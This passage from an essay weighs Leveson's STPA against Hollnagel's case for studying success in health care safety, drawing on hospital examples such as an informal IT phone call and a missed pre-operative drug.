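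- Success can teach the wrong lesson. Staff who skip a step a hundred times without harm may conclude that skipping it is safe. Operators had used the Therac-25 hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose.
- People can adapt only if the system lets them. They need to be able to detect a problem, get accurate information in time and have some means of acting. At Fukushima, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed.

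The last argument is the strongest. It applies to the doctor at 3 a.m., who didn't know how often the alert misses patients, so praising his flexibility would not have helped him.

Her case against studying success is weaker. She writes that investigators already know why things usually go right, because somebody trained the people and designed the devices for that purpose. In a hospital this is often false. Nobody designed the technician's phone call to the IT department, yet it kept the alert working for years. An analyst who studied only the missed patient might never learn about the call.

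One of Leveson's own cases supports Hollnagel on this point. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This type of operation was new and required the drug, but nobody had told her, and the doctor was unsure who was responsible. After the third such event, the hospital used Leveson's methods to investigate. To explain the omission, the investigators had to know how nurses normally prepared patients.

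The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Leveson agrees that people usually vary how they work for good reasons, and she wants systems that let them do so safely. Hollnagel's books may also answer some of her criticisms, since she is his opponent and chose the passages she quotes.

The Veterans Affairs study and the opioid clinic show that analysts can draw a usable control structure for a health care organisation, so the objection fails if it means that STPA can't be used in hospitals. No one has tested whether STPA misses more in a hospital than in an aircraft. Its weak point is probably informal work, because a control structure shows only the authority and information that people tell the analysts about. The constructed hospital could reduce this weakness with little effort by having an analyst spend a few shifts on the wards and in the laboratory before the team draws its diagram.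 If the analyst found out about the technician's phone call, the team could make it a formal duty that someone else covers during holidays.
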